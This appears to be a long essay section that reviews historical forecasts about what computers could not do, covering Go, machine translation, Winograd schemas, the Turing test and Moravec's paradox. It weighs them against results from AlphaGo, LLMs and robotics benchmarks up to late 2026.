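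In 1997, just after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut told a reporter that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". In the Deccan Herald article *Recognising artifice artificial intelligence*, the reporter calls this the prevailing wisdom of the time. Hut reasoned that a reasonably intelligent person could learn the game and beat every existing program within a few months. Because he argued from how existing programs performed, his mistake is weaker evidence of a folk theory than Dreyfus's. A computer beat humans at Go 19 years later, and Hut then admitted that he had been "way off".

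AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, proved him wrong. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one, as Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* reports. AlphaGo relied on two neural networks, which IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025) describes briefly: a *policy network* that picks moves and a *value network* that predicts who will win.

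DeepMind first trained a policy network to give higher probability to the moves strong players had chosen in their games. Versions of the network then played one another, and training made the moves that led to wins more likely. The value network learned to predict the winner from positions in such games. No programmer had to define danger or territory for either network.

During a match, the networks guided a *Monte Carlo tree search*. Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* explains that this technique uses statistics as a shortcut, so the program doesn't have to play out every possible outcome. In simplified form, the search at each position follows the move *a* for which this sum is largest:

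$$Q(a) + c\,\frac{P(a)}{1 + N(a)}$$

Here *Q* is the average result of the continuations tried after that move, *P* is the probability the policy network gives the move, *N* is the number of times the search has tried it, and *c* is a constant. Early on, the search mostly explores moves to which the policy network gives a high probability. As it tries a move more often, the second term shrinks and *Q* counts for more. The policy network's role corresponds to what Dreyfus called zeroing in, and the search's role to what he called counting out.

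The zeroing in was powerful by itself. DeepMind reported that its policy network, playing without looking ahead, won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong program that relied on search. Critics had thought that a digital computer could not make this kind of judgement, which takes in the whole board and which nobody can reduce to explicit rules.

In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo's move 37 placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, higher than convention recommended at that stage. Some commentators took it for a mistake, but it proved excellent. DeepMind said the policy network had estimated the chance of a human playing there at about one in 10,000. If AlphaGo had only imitated people, it would almost certainly have played elsewhere. It chose the move because the continuations scored well, and the value network that helped score them had learned from the program's own games.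 In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind co-founder Hassabis (2026) calls the move creative and says the victory came a decade before many experts had thought possible.

Fan Hui, the European champion, lost to AlphaGo a few months before Lee did. He told Scientific American that if he hadn't known it was a computer, he might have thought it "a little strange, but a very strong player".

### How much of Dreyfus's case survives

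Armstrong and colleagues consider Dreyfus's 1965 report remarkably prescient. He correctly predicted that the optimism of the time would fade, and he understood why computers would struggle with ambiguity. They think his main error was to push his predictions to extremes.

A more generous defence is that Dreyfus meant only programs that follow hand-written rules. London Review of Books (2016) describes his target as computers programmed to manipulate symbolic representations. In a later essay, Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, contrasted this school, which used logic, with a rival school that used statistics, took learning as its model of intelligence and tried to simulate neurons. On this reading AlphaGo vindicates him, because it learned from examples and beat a champion, whereas programs that depended on hand-written Go knowledge never came close.

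But Dreyfus's 1965 report also claimed, more broadly, that significant progress on games like chess and Go had to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", and in the long run for "non-digital automata". A reviewer in The New York Review of Books took him to mean that no computer could conceivably imitate zeroing in. AlphaGo's networks, however, run on digital chips. Dreyfus had overlooked the possibility that an ordinary computer, following exact instructions, could simulate a network whose judgements nobody had written down as rules. He had discussed an early program that learned, Arthur Samuel's checkers player, which had beaten a former Connecticut champion, but he attributed its success to counting out, which is feasible in checkers.

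If the condition in his forecast is that programmers must write the rules, the forecast is right for Go but wrong for chess, where people wrote most of Deep Blue's evaluation function by hand. As a forecast about digital computers in general, it is wrong for both games.

His description of human players may still be correct. Neither program's success shows that people count unconsciously, and a machine's learned judgement can differ from a person's in surprising ways. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine used a weakness that another program had discovered to beat KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, in 14 of 15 games. He slowly encircled its stones, a threat that a human player would probably have seen.

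### Hofstadter changes his mind

Hofstadter was unimpressed by Deep Blue at first. "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" he says in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, arguing that its victory reveals nothing about how Kasparov understands a chessboard. This is a reasonable complaint from someone who studies human thought, but his 1979 speculation was about what a program could do, and Deep Blue's victory had already shown it to be wrong.

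Hofstadter sounded very different in *Doug Hofstadter*, a 2023 interview with the podcast host Amy Jo Kim. He now listed Deep Blue's victory among the events that had brought down his "whole intellectual edifice", followed by the defeat of top Go players, better machine translation and computer-written poetry. He called the experience traumatic. He was also surprised that LLMs could do so much when signals pass through their networks in only one direction, and he wondered whether the human mind was less complex than he had imagined.

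Hofstadter told Kim that he had never seen any reason in principle why computers could not rival human intelligence. He had expected it to take hundreds of years, because the computers he grew up programming were so rigid that a single typing error could ruin a program.

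## Translation, common sense and conversation

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and linguist who helped found the field of machine translation, ruled out in 1960 the progress that later shook Hofstadter. He believed that in June 1952 he had probably been the only person in the world who spent more than half his time on the problem. By the end of 1958 the equivalent of more than 200 people were working on it full-time, and many of them felt that a working system was close. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel (1960) called this an illusion. He thought he could almost prove that fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable, "not only in the near future but altogether". He defined high quality as the work of an average qualified translator, mistakes included.

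Bar-Hillel's proof is in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). In its example, a boy called John is looking for his toy box and finds it, and the sentence to be translated is "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, and a translator usually needs a different word for each. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to choose the right meaning, although every competent reader does so without thinking.

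Bar-Hillel considered two ways a machine might choose the right meaning of "pen". Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had prompted much of the early research, had suggested that a machine look at enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for intelligent readers, who know without being told in the passage that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen. His colleagues usually proposed giving the machine this knowledge. That would take a "universal encyclopedia", which he dismissed as "utterly chimerical", arguing that people know infinitely many facts. Anyone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts when they need them. Bar-Hillel could imagine a machine doing the same, but he knew of no serious proposal for building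 one.

He was willing to assume that such sentences were rare in some scientific texts. But if they occurred at all, a human editor would have to check the machine's work.

Elsewhere in the survey, Bar-Hillel qualified his "never", writing that machines would never translate consistently well if they were unable to learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word". In an earlier version of the argument, Bar-Hillel (1959) had listed machines that learn to translate among the problems worth investigating. The appendix doesn't mention the condition about learning, so a reader who knew only the story of the box would think the forecast covered every possible computer.

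### What ALPAC concluded

In 1966 the US National Academy of Sciences' Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) reported in *Language and Machines* that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". Government agencies had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work over ten years. Hutchins (1996) notes that people often forget or misunderstand what the committee wrote. ALPAC did not call machine translation impossible, and it quoted the researcher Victor Yngve, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would be feasible some day.

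The committee relied mostly on measurements. Readers of unedited machine translations of Russian physics texts were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Editing the output by hand took about as long as translating from scratch. The committee also saw no pressing need for machine translation, since the US Employment Service had about 500 translators looking for work and no requests for a full-time translator.

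ALPAC printed samples of machine translations of an article on space biology. The US Air Force's system listed "onion/bow" among the plants in an experiment, because the Russian word *luk* can mean either, and it translated the Russian for "cells of different tissues" as "cages of different fabrics". The kind of ambiguity Bar-Hillel described was evidently common in real scientific prose.

ALPAC's forecast was right for the following years, and it owes little to a theory of the mind. The exception is Yngve's remark that translation would be adequate only when the machine could "understand" what it was translating. The committee quoted this remark and approved of his persistence.

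### Pronouns that were meant to require thought

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist, turned the same kind of ambiguity into a test in 2010. He wanted an alternative to Turing's imitation game, in which a program can conceal its limits with jokes and evasions. *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, describes pairs of sentences modelled on an example by the AI researcher Terry Winograd. The best-known pair begins with "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", and the question is what is too big.

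A reader can work it out from facts about containers. If one thing doesn't fit inside another, either the thing going in is too big or the container is too small. The trophy is going in, so "too big" describes the trophy. If the sentence said "small" instead of "big", "too small" would describe the suitcase for the same reason.

The examiner uses one version of each pair, chosen at random. A program that always picks the first noun, or the noun nearest the pronoun, gives the same answer to both versions and so scores 50% on average. Levesque and his colleagues also expected the two versions to defeat programs that count which words tend to occur together. They called the test "Google-proof" and wrote that access to a large body of English text "would likely not help much". They thought the most likely way to pass was to write common-sense knowledge in a formal language and give the machine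 procedures for reasoning with it. They added that if statistical methods worked better, "so be it".

### Hofstadter on Google Translate

Hofstadter made a similar case against a program already in wide use. In *The Shallowness of Google Translate*, a 2018 essay in The Atlantic, he gave the program a short text about a couple who own two of everything, including his car and her car. The French possessive agrees with the car, not its owner, so the program wrote *sa voiture et sa voiture*, and the sentence lost its point. A person who had pictured the couple's home would have added a word or two to show whose car was whose.

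Hofstadter concluded that the program processed words without any idea of what they referred to. He thought machines might one day translate novels, poems and puns admirably, but only once they were as full of ideas, emotions and experiences as people. He believed that was still extremely far off.

### The premise that failed

These critics shared a picture of the mind in which language comes last and depends on every other ability. They thought a machine would need knowledge and reasoning, and for Hofstadter something like a life, before it could use language well. *Can Translation Be Mechanized?* (Bar-Hillel, 1954) had listed what a translator of novels needs, including imagination, creative ability and preferably time spent living among speakers of the language. Time's *Translation Trouble* reported Bar-Hillel's view that no one could build the necessary cultural and artistic abilities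 into a machine. *The Future of Machine Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1962) contrasted translation, which takes "a good amount of intelligence", with the long calculations that computers had already mastered.

The argument has three premises:

1. Using language well depends on facts about the world that the text does not state.
2. A machine can get those facts only from somewhere other than text, either from programmers who write them down as rules or from experience of its own.
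3. Programmers cannot write down enough of them, and machines will not have the experience for a very long time.

The forecast that machines would not use language well for a very long time rested on three claims: using language well requires knowing unstated facts, nobody has written a universal encyclopedia of those facts, and a machine cannot learn them from text. The toy box example supports the first claim, and the second is also true, but the third was wrong.

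Text prediction makes this possible because unstated facts affect which words come next. Suppose a training text says that the box was in the pen and that John climbed over the side to get it. If the network has treated the pen as a writing tool, it will give "climbed" too low a probability, and training will adjust its weights. Other texts describe children asleep in pens, or pens leaking in shirt pockets. Across millions of such passages, the network predicts better if its weights reflect the sizes and uses of both kinds of pen.

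The same holds for Bar-Hillel's chairs. If a story has eight chairs and nine guests, someone will probably have to stand. No one could store a separate fact for every combination of chairs and guests, but a network that has learned to do something like compare the two numbers will predict the next words in many such stories.

Bar-Hillel was right that the passage about John doesn't contain the sizes of boxes and pens. Weaver's suggestion would have failed for a machine given only that passage. The missing information was in other texts, but in 1960 no machine could have stored or learned from enough of them.

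This makes the role of folk psychology harder to judge. Bar-Hillel was thinking of programs that contained only the knowledge people had typed in, so his assumption partly reflected an accurate view of the technology. Levesque and colleagues had less excuse, because they knew that statistical methods already dominated language processing, yet expected those methods to fail on problems that people solve by thinking. But the programs of their day did little better than chance on Winograd's puzzles, so Levesque and colleagues also had some evidence for their view.

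### How machines beat the Winograd test

The only competition took place in 2016 and offered a $25,000 prize, according to Commonsense Reasoning, the group that promoted it. Six systems attempted 60 preliminary pronoun problems, and the best scored 58%. Most of the others relied on hand-written knowledge that covered the published examples, and they did no better than chance on new ones.

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes the breakthrough, which came in 2019. On a standard set of 273 questions, a network trained on large amounts of text scored 72.5% in May and another scored 90.1% in November, compared with around 95% for people. Researchers had fine-tuned some of these networks on similar puzzles.

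In the simplest version of the method, the program replaces the pronoun with each candidate and uses the network to compare the probabilities of the resulting sentences. If "because the trophy is too big" is more probable than "because the suitcase is too big", the program chooses "the trophy". When "big" is changed to "small", the suitcase version has to be more probable for the program to be correct.

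But the questions were less Google-proof than intended. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and "it" has to be repaired. People often write about repairing roofs and rarely about repairing trees, so a program can choose the roof without working out what happened. A 2018 analysis found that such associations were enough to answer 37 of the 273 questions, or 13.6%.

The 37 easy questions cannot account for most of the score. A system with 90.1% got 246 questions right. Even if it answered all 37 by association, it also got 209 of the other 236 right, or 89%. A 2021 critique by Elazar and others raised more serious doubts. They blamed lenient scoring, further clues in the questions, and knowledge that had leaked in from the training data. When they corrected for these, performance fell significantly.

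Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the test's designers, accept that machines have largely overcome the challenge. They also conclude that solving Winograd schemas is no substitute for common-sense reasoning, which in 2022 they still considered one of AI's major unsolved problems. They based their view that common sense was unsolved on the errors of systems that have since been replaced. Their view that the schemas are no substitute for it is harder to dismiss, because a few hundred sentences about pronouns cover very little of what people know.

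Hofstadter had predicted this outcome. In a February 2011 email to Ernest Davis, he wrote that the challenge would inspire "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved it without solving the problem of understanding. Kocijan and colleagues say he was right, but he was only partly right about the method. He expected engineers to find tricks for one narrow kind of puzzle, while the systems that succeeded got most of their ability from general training on text, which also improved their performance on many other tasks.

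### Verdicts on translation

Bar-Hillel's claim that no imaginable program could choose the right meaning of "pen" is wrong. Networks trained on text solve most puzzles like the trophy one, which depends on the same knowledge of relative size. His more careful claim, which covers only machines that cannot learn, is right, since no translation system built from hand-written rules has consistently matched a qualified translator.

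Ordinary translation tests are too easy for current systems. The Conference on Machine Translation compares systems every year, and in 2025 its organisers looked for harder source texts and subtitled their findings *Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets*. This doesn't establish that machines equal an average professional translator on every kind of document. Hofstadter's standard is higher still, since he asked for admirable translation of literature and puns, and success with news reports or manuals cannot show that a machine has met it.

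### Turing's forecast for the year 2000

In 1950 Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling a machine from a person after five minutes of questions. He thought a computer with storage of about 10⁹ binary digits would be enough. This optimistic forecast about conversation is the only one here with both a date and a number.

No machine is known to have met this standard by 2000. Later contests produced supposed winners, including the chatbot Eugene Goostman, which Kocijan and colleagues describe as clearly non-intelligent. Controlled tests of LLMs came much later. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) used a simplified version in which each interrogator talked to only one partner. People judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and actual humans to be human 67% of the time.

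Turing's own version, in which the interrogator compares a person and a machine, is harder for the machine. Jones and Bergen released results from this version in March 2025 and published them in full as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. Each interrogator messaged a person and an AI system at the same time, on a split screen, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. Some of the models had instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, they also tested ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

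| System | Interrogators chose the machine as human | Interrogators were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with character | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with character | 56% | 44% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, without | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, without | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o, without | 21% | 79% |

When given a character to play, GPT-4.5 passed for human significantly more often than the real people it competed against. Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if interrogators do no better than chance. Turing forecast only that interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa met that standard even without a character, at least when the two groups of participants are combined.

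The researchers then ran 396 games of 15 minutes each, replacing GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 because OpenAI had retired the older model. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, models also passed as human in these longer conversations.

Turing therefore correctly predicted what machines would do, but they did it roughly a quarter of a century later than he expected. He also underestimated the storage required. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion weights, so even at one binary digit per weight it would need about 400 times the storage he allowed.

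Passing is weaker evidence of intelligence than Turing had hoped. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The reason they gave most often for their choices was the way a witness wrote, and some took a mistake or a gap in knowledge as a sign of humanity. When GPT-4o was not given a character to play, it did no better than ELIZA, a far less capable program. Bergen thinks the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

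### Does fluent output require understanding?

Critics can reply that none of these results involves understanding. The philosopher John Searle makes this argument with the Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions for manipulating the characters. People outside the room believe he knows the language, but he doesn't understand the questions or his answers. Searle concludes that a system can behave as if it understands without understanding anything.

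Levesque and colleagues answer that a system without understanding could almost certainly not produce such complex behaviour, because it would be too large to fit in the universe. This is a strong objection to a rulebook that lists a reply to every possible conversation, but it has less force against an LLM, which produces its replies without such a list and fits on ordinary computer hardware. Someone who agrees with Levesque may take this as a sign that the LLM has some understanding, while someone who agrees with Searle will say that the LLM is still following a set of instructions, only a more compact one.

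If Searle's reply is right, some of the original claims could still be true. Hofstadter may have been right that Google Translate had no idea what a car was, and good translations from a later system would not refute him. Searle's reply also counts against the strongest claim Levesque and his colleagues considered, that anything able to answer their questions is almost certainly thinking as people do. They preferred the weaker claim that it is doing something we would call thinking if a person did it.

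The reply that today's systems translate without understanding does not show that the forecasts were right, because Yngve and Hofstadter both held that good translation requires understanding. Either they were wrong about that requirement, or systems that translate well have whatever understanding the task takes and acquired it much sooner than Hofstadter expected. The reply does not support Bar-Hillel's forecast either, since he asked only whether a computer could determine which pen the box was in.

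## Moravec's paradox: reasoning easy, perception hard

Bar-Hillel and Hofstadter ranked tasks by how much thought they demand of a person, and expected machines to master the most demanding ones last. The roboticist Hans Moravec reversed this ranking in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that it is "comparatively easy" to make computers match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, and "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and mobility. Researchers now call this contrast Moravec's paradox.

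*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes the experience behind the paradox. By 1965 computers could prove theorems and solve calculus problems about as well as college freshmen. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers, but the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table. Around 1990, Carnegie Mellon, Moravec's university, had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but a robot that could find and move the pieces would still have been complex and unreliable.

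Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain became very efficient at both. People don't appreciate these abilities because all humans and most animals have them. Rational thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and the brain is not well organised for it. People didn't see how bad they were at it until computers arrived, because they had nothing better to compare themselves with.

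Moravec also made rough estimates of the gap. From the retina's nerve circuits, he estimated that a computer would need a billion calculations per second to match the retina, which required a leading supercomputer at the time. He thought the average computer was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas of reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable in perception, movement and common sense.

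Moravec reversed the folk ranking of difficulty but kept its categories, so he still predicted what would be hard for machines from a list of human faculties. His treatment of common sense shows the risk of relying on those categories. He grouped it with perception, citing a medical program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. But LLMs later learned enough from text to solve most commonsense puzzles like the one about the trophy and the suitcase, while robots still struggled to put a dish in a rack.

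Moravec expected hardware to match even the best-developed parts of human intelligence in less than fifty years, whereas many people who now cite the paradox treat it as a permanent limit. He wrongly predicted that the first "universal robots", due between about 2000 and 2010, would clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients. He did not expect robots that reason like people until 2030 to 2040, because he thought a reasoning program would first need tidy information from a robot's simulation of its surroundings. LLMs learned to reason from text instead.

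### Image recognition after 2012

Computer vision used to be a standard example of the paradox. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan observes in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that people no longer mention this example, because machines became good at vision.

In the 2012 ImageNet contest, programs had five guesses to name the main object in a photograph. A neural network called AlexNet failed on 15.3% of them, and its nearest rival on 26.2%. By 2015 the best networks made fewer mistakes on this test than a trained human volunteer. The main ideas behind these networks dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book, but they needed the speed of graphics chips. In 1991 Moravec had listed neural nets among the fads that produce a simple demonstration and then bog down on real problems.

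Recognising objects became much easier for machines within a few years of 2012, and the evolutionary history of sight cannot explain that change. We therefore cannot predict when machines will acquire a skill from how long ago humans evolved it. Moravec has a partial defence, since he had estimated that vision needed far more computing power than robots had, and graphics chips supplied it. But that defence relies on his estimate of computing power, and his evolutionary argument adds little to it.

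Recognising an object is only part of what Moravec meant by perception. A robot also has to judge where a mug is and how to hold it, and these abilities have taken much longer to develop.

### Erdil's argument from differences between people

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*, tried to repair the evolutionary explanation. Age alone cannot be enough, Erdil argued, because basic communication is an old skill and computers already exchange information far faster than people do. The revised argument has five steps:

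1. The human genome holds about 400 megabytes of information, far too little to specify the brain's 100 trillion or so connections. Evolution can have designed only the brain's general layout, some basic instincts and its way of learning. Each person learns the rest.
2. By the age of 30, a brain has performed the equivalent of 10²³ to 10²⁵ calculations. Leading AI systems use at least as many and learn from much more data. Where people still do better, their brains must have better learning methods.
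3. Natural selection has improved these methods most for skills that are old and that strongly affect how many descendants someone leaves. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Communication is old, but being good at it helps little when nobody else is, and abstract reasoning is too new.
4. Heavy selection leaves only small differences between people. Nobody's genes make their metabolism ten times as efficient as someone else's, but one mathematician may be ten times as productive as another.
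5. People judge how hard a task is by how far the best performers surpass the average one. They therefore mistake a skill that everyone has to a similar degree for an easy one.

Erdil expects automation to come earlier for tasks where equal training leaves a wider gap between the median person and the best people. For example, two people can study mathematics for the same number of years and one can become far better, while two people who have walked for the same number of years walk about equally well. Machines should therefore master mathematics before walking.

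The third step is partly circular. Erdil cites AI's poor performance at certain skills as one reason to think that evolution found better designs for them, though he concedes that this is not decisive. The gap between performers also depends on what is measured. Ordinary walking leaves little room to excel, but people with equal training in tennis or ballet, which are also skills of perception and movement, can differ enormously. Erdil calls the gap one signal among many.

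The availability of training data is a simpler explanation for much of the same ordering. Developers can collect vast amounts of text and code, but few recordings of plumbers' hand movements. Erdil treats data as a separate cause, so when a forecast comes true, it is hard to tell how much of the result evolution explains.

*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) applied the argument to the whole US labour market. Three AI models scored more than 19,000 job tasks on differences in human performance, available data, tacit knowledge and the brain's advantage in learning methods. Management, science and engineering scored as most exposed to automation, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as least exposed. This closely matches Erdil's own list, but it is weak support for the theory because the models' instructions explained the theory and used software tasks as examples,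 which Schaal acknowledges may have influenced the scores. The index also predicts automation without measuring whether any has happened.

Erdil's list can be compared with what AI systems have done since:

| Kind of work | Erdil's forecast | Evidence by late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract parts of mathematics and science | Early | AI systems have proved new theorems | Right for mathematics |
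| Software engineering | Early | LLMs write and run code in long tasks | Right for much of the work |
| Novels, music and digital art | Early | Trained readers preferred a fine-tuned LLM's short passages, which says little about novels | Partly right |
| Parts of senior management | Early, mainly by making managers more productive | No adequate test | Cannot be scored yet |
| Car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons | Late | Robots still fail at simpler household tasks | Right so far |

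The order is right so far, but it was not hard to predict. In December 2024 LLMs already wrote useful code and robots lagged behind, so anyone extrapolating from progress at the time would have produced a similar list. Senior management may eventually be a better test, because Erdil thinks managers differ greatly in ability but expects a severe shortage of data about their work.

### Narayanan's selection argument

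Narayanan objects that nobody has ever tested Moravec's paradox, although researchers repeat it as fact. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), for example, presents both the paradox and its evolutionary explanation as established. Even before Moravec's book appeared, Allen Newell had called it a "myth" that higher reasoning was relatively easy to automate and recognition very difficult (in a 1983 history of the field, quoted by ragu.meadow.cafe).

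A proper test would compare how hard a sample of tasks is for people and for machines, but choosing the sample is difficult. Researchers are interested in tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, such as playing football, because people prove that these can be done. They are also interested in tasks that are hard for people and easy for machines, such as searching the web, because these are useful. They rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices.

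An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose there are 100 tasks, with 25 of each kind, and researchers discuss only 5 of the 25 in each cell where people and machines agree:

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | *a* = 25, of which researchers discuss 5 | *b* = 25 |
| Hard for people | *c* = 25 | *d* = 25, of which researchers discuss 5 |

The correlation for a table like this is 1 if people and machines always agree about what is hard, and −1 if they always disagree:

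$$\varphi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

For all 100 tasks, it is zero. For the 60 tasks that researchers discuss, it is strongly negative:

$$\frac{25 \times 25 - 25 \times 25}{50 \times 50} = 0 \qquad\qquad \frac{5 \times 5 - 25 \times 25}{30 \times 30} \approx -0.67$$

Selection can even reverse a real relationship. If each agreeing cell held 40 tasks and each of the others 10, the true correlation would be 0.6. If people discussed only one in five of the agreeing tasks but all of the others, the correlation among the discussed tasks would be −0.11.

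The example proves that selection could produce the paradox, but not that it did. Nobody has a complete list of tasks from which to draw a fair sample, so the true correlation is unknown.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) set AI agents 108 long computer tasks, such as submitting an expense claim with receipts scattered across several applications. Of the tasks that people found hard, 76.3% were also hard for agents, which is the opposite of what the paradox implies. But only 11.1% of the tasks that people found easy were easy for agents. *OSWorld 2.0* was designed to challenge current agents, so there was a reason to leave out tasks that were easy for both people and agents.

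*CogToM* (2026) tests whether LLMs can reason about other people's minds. On most kinds of question, the models' accuracy roughly matched how often two human experts agreed on the answer. On the exceptions, the experts agreed more than 90% of the time but the models' average accuracy was between 30% and 80%, and was lowest on questions about perception. *CogToM* treats these exceptions as evidence for Moravec's paradox, but most of its results are evidence against it. Agreement between experts is also only a rough measure of how easy a question is.

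### Open-ended reasoning and verifiers

Narayanan also doubts that reasoning is easy for machines. Programs that reason with symbols did well in closed domains such as chess, where the rules cover everything that can happen, but failed elsewhere. He wrote in January 2026 that AI could not yet reason well enough to replace human experts in open-ended fields such as law and scientific research. One reason might be a lack of verifiers. A chess program can play millions of games and find out immediately who won, but a program that writes legal arguments has no similarly quick way to learn which ones are good.

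AI's success in mathematics, where a computer can check a formal proof, supports the point about verifiers. It also shows that a field with reliable checks can include some of the hardest reasoning people do.

Results for office work in June 2026 supported Narayanan's doubts. The best agent in *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of tasks that took people a median of about 1.6 hours. The same model had scored 83.5% on an earlier version of the benchmark, whose tasks took people around two minutes. Agents could click and write code well enough, but they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived partway through, and guessed when they should have asked the user. Developers have since released stronger models, so the 20.6% figure is already out of date.

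Every *OSWorld 2.0* task comes with automatic checks, about 27 on average, so a lack of verifiers does not fully explain these failures. Developers also need enough realistic tasks to train a model against such checks. The same is true of housework, where a camera can easily confirm that a plate is in the dishwasher.

Robotics is where Narayanan thinks the paradox gives "false comfort". People who believe that physical skills are inherently hard may assume that machines will acquire them slowly, although vision had already shown how suddenly this can change. (He would rather people prepared for technologies that already exist than tried to predict the next breakthrough.)

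### Robots in late 2026

In July 2023 Google announced RT-2, an LLM also trained on images that could generate a robot's movements directly. Developers call such a system a vision-language-action model. It takes in camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the cup", and outputs movements for the robot's arms and hands. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, compares RT-2's importance to that of GPT-3.

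Videos are poor evidence of what robots can do. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, warns that a video may show the one success in 100 attempts. Black (2026), in *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype*, writes that a person is often operating the robot by remote control. Success rates are better evidence, even when they come from the company that built the robot.

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, which can control a humanoid robot's whole body, on 30 July 2026. In the announcement, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) said that most robots still do narrow, repetitive work, following programmed routines or a human operator. The company's own results, reported in humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, were uneven. The robot succeeded in 76.3% of attempts to pick things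 up from a shelf and 45.7% of attempts from the floor. It succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in.

Its successor, Gemini Robotics 2.5, followed on 10 November. DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks and reported success rates 30% to 100% higher than its earlier baseline, depending on task type. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), success rates rose from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging mug, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

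In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and sorted them into the order the line needed. It succeeded 96% of the time. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long they took or how fast the line ran. If the rate applies to each bracket, the robot would fail on one in 25, which could be too many for a car factory.

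General-purpose LLMs can control robots too. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested several of them on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised a task five times, then attempted it in ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it had written. Across ten tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

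Every model walked the robot to its destination in every navigation test, and Astra took a part from a conveyor belt and fitted it onto a cart in all ten attempts. But in 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, the models got a total of five dishes into the rack, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine. These tests were simulated, so a real robot might do worse.

Robots have improved quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) scores control systems using the odds that one outperforms another. The leading system's score rose 2.4-fold in one year, then more than ninefold in the next three months. A ninefold higher score doesn't mean that a system can do nine times as many tasks. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43%. Robots are still slow, and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved,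 but Narayanan's warning about false comfort looks sound.

LLMs now hold the top two places in Playground's index, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. This is unexpected under both the folk ranking and Moravec's, since both place skill with words far from skill with hands. The advantage depends on the test, however. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 90% of attempts at a difficult object-selection task, at about $5 an attempt, compared with 30% for conventional control software. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes another comparison, in which four LLMs beat specialist systems at following instructions and understanding space but lost to one of them at tasks such as opening doors and pouring.

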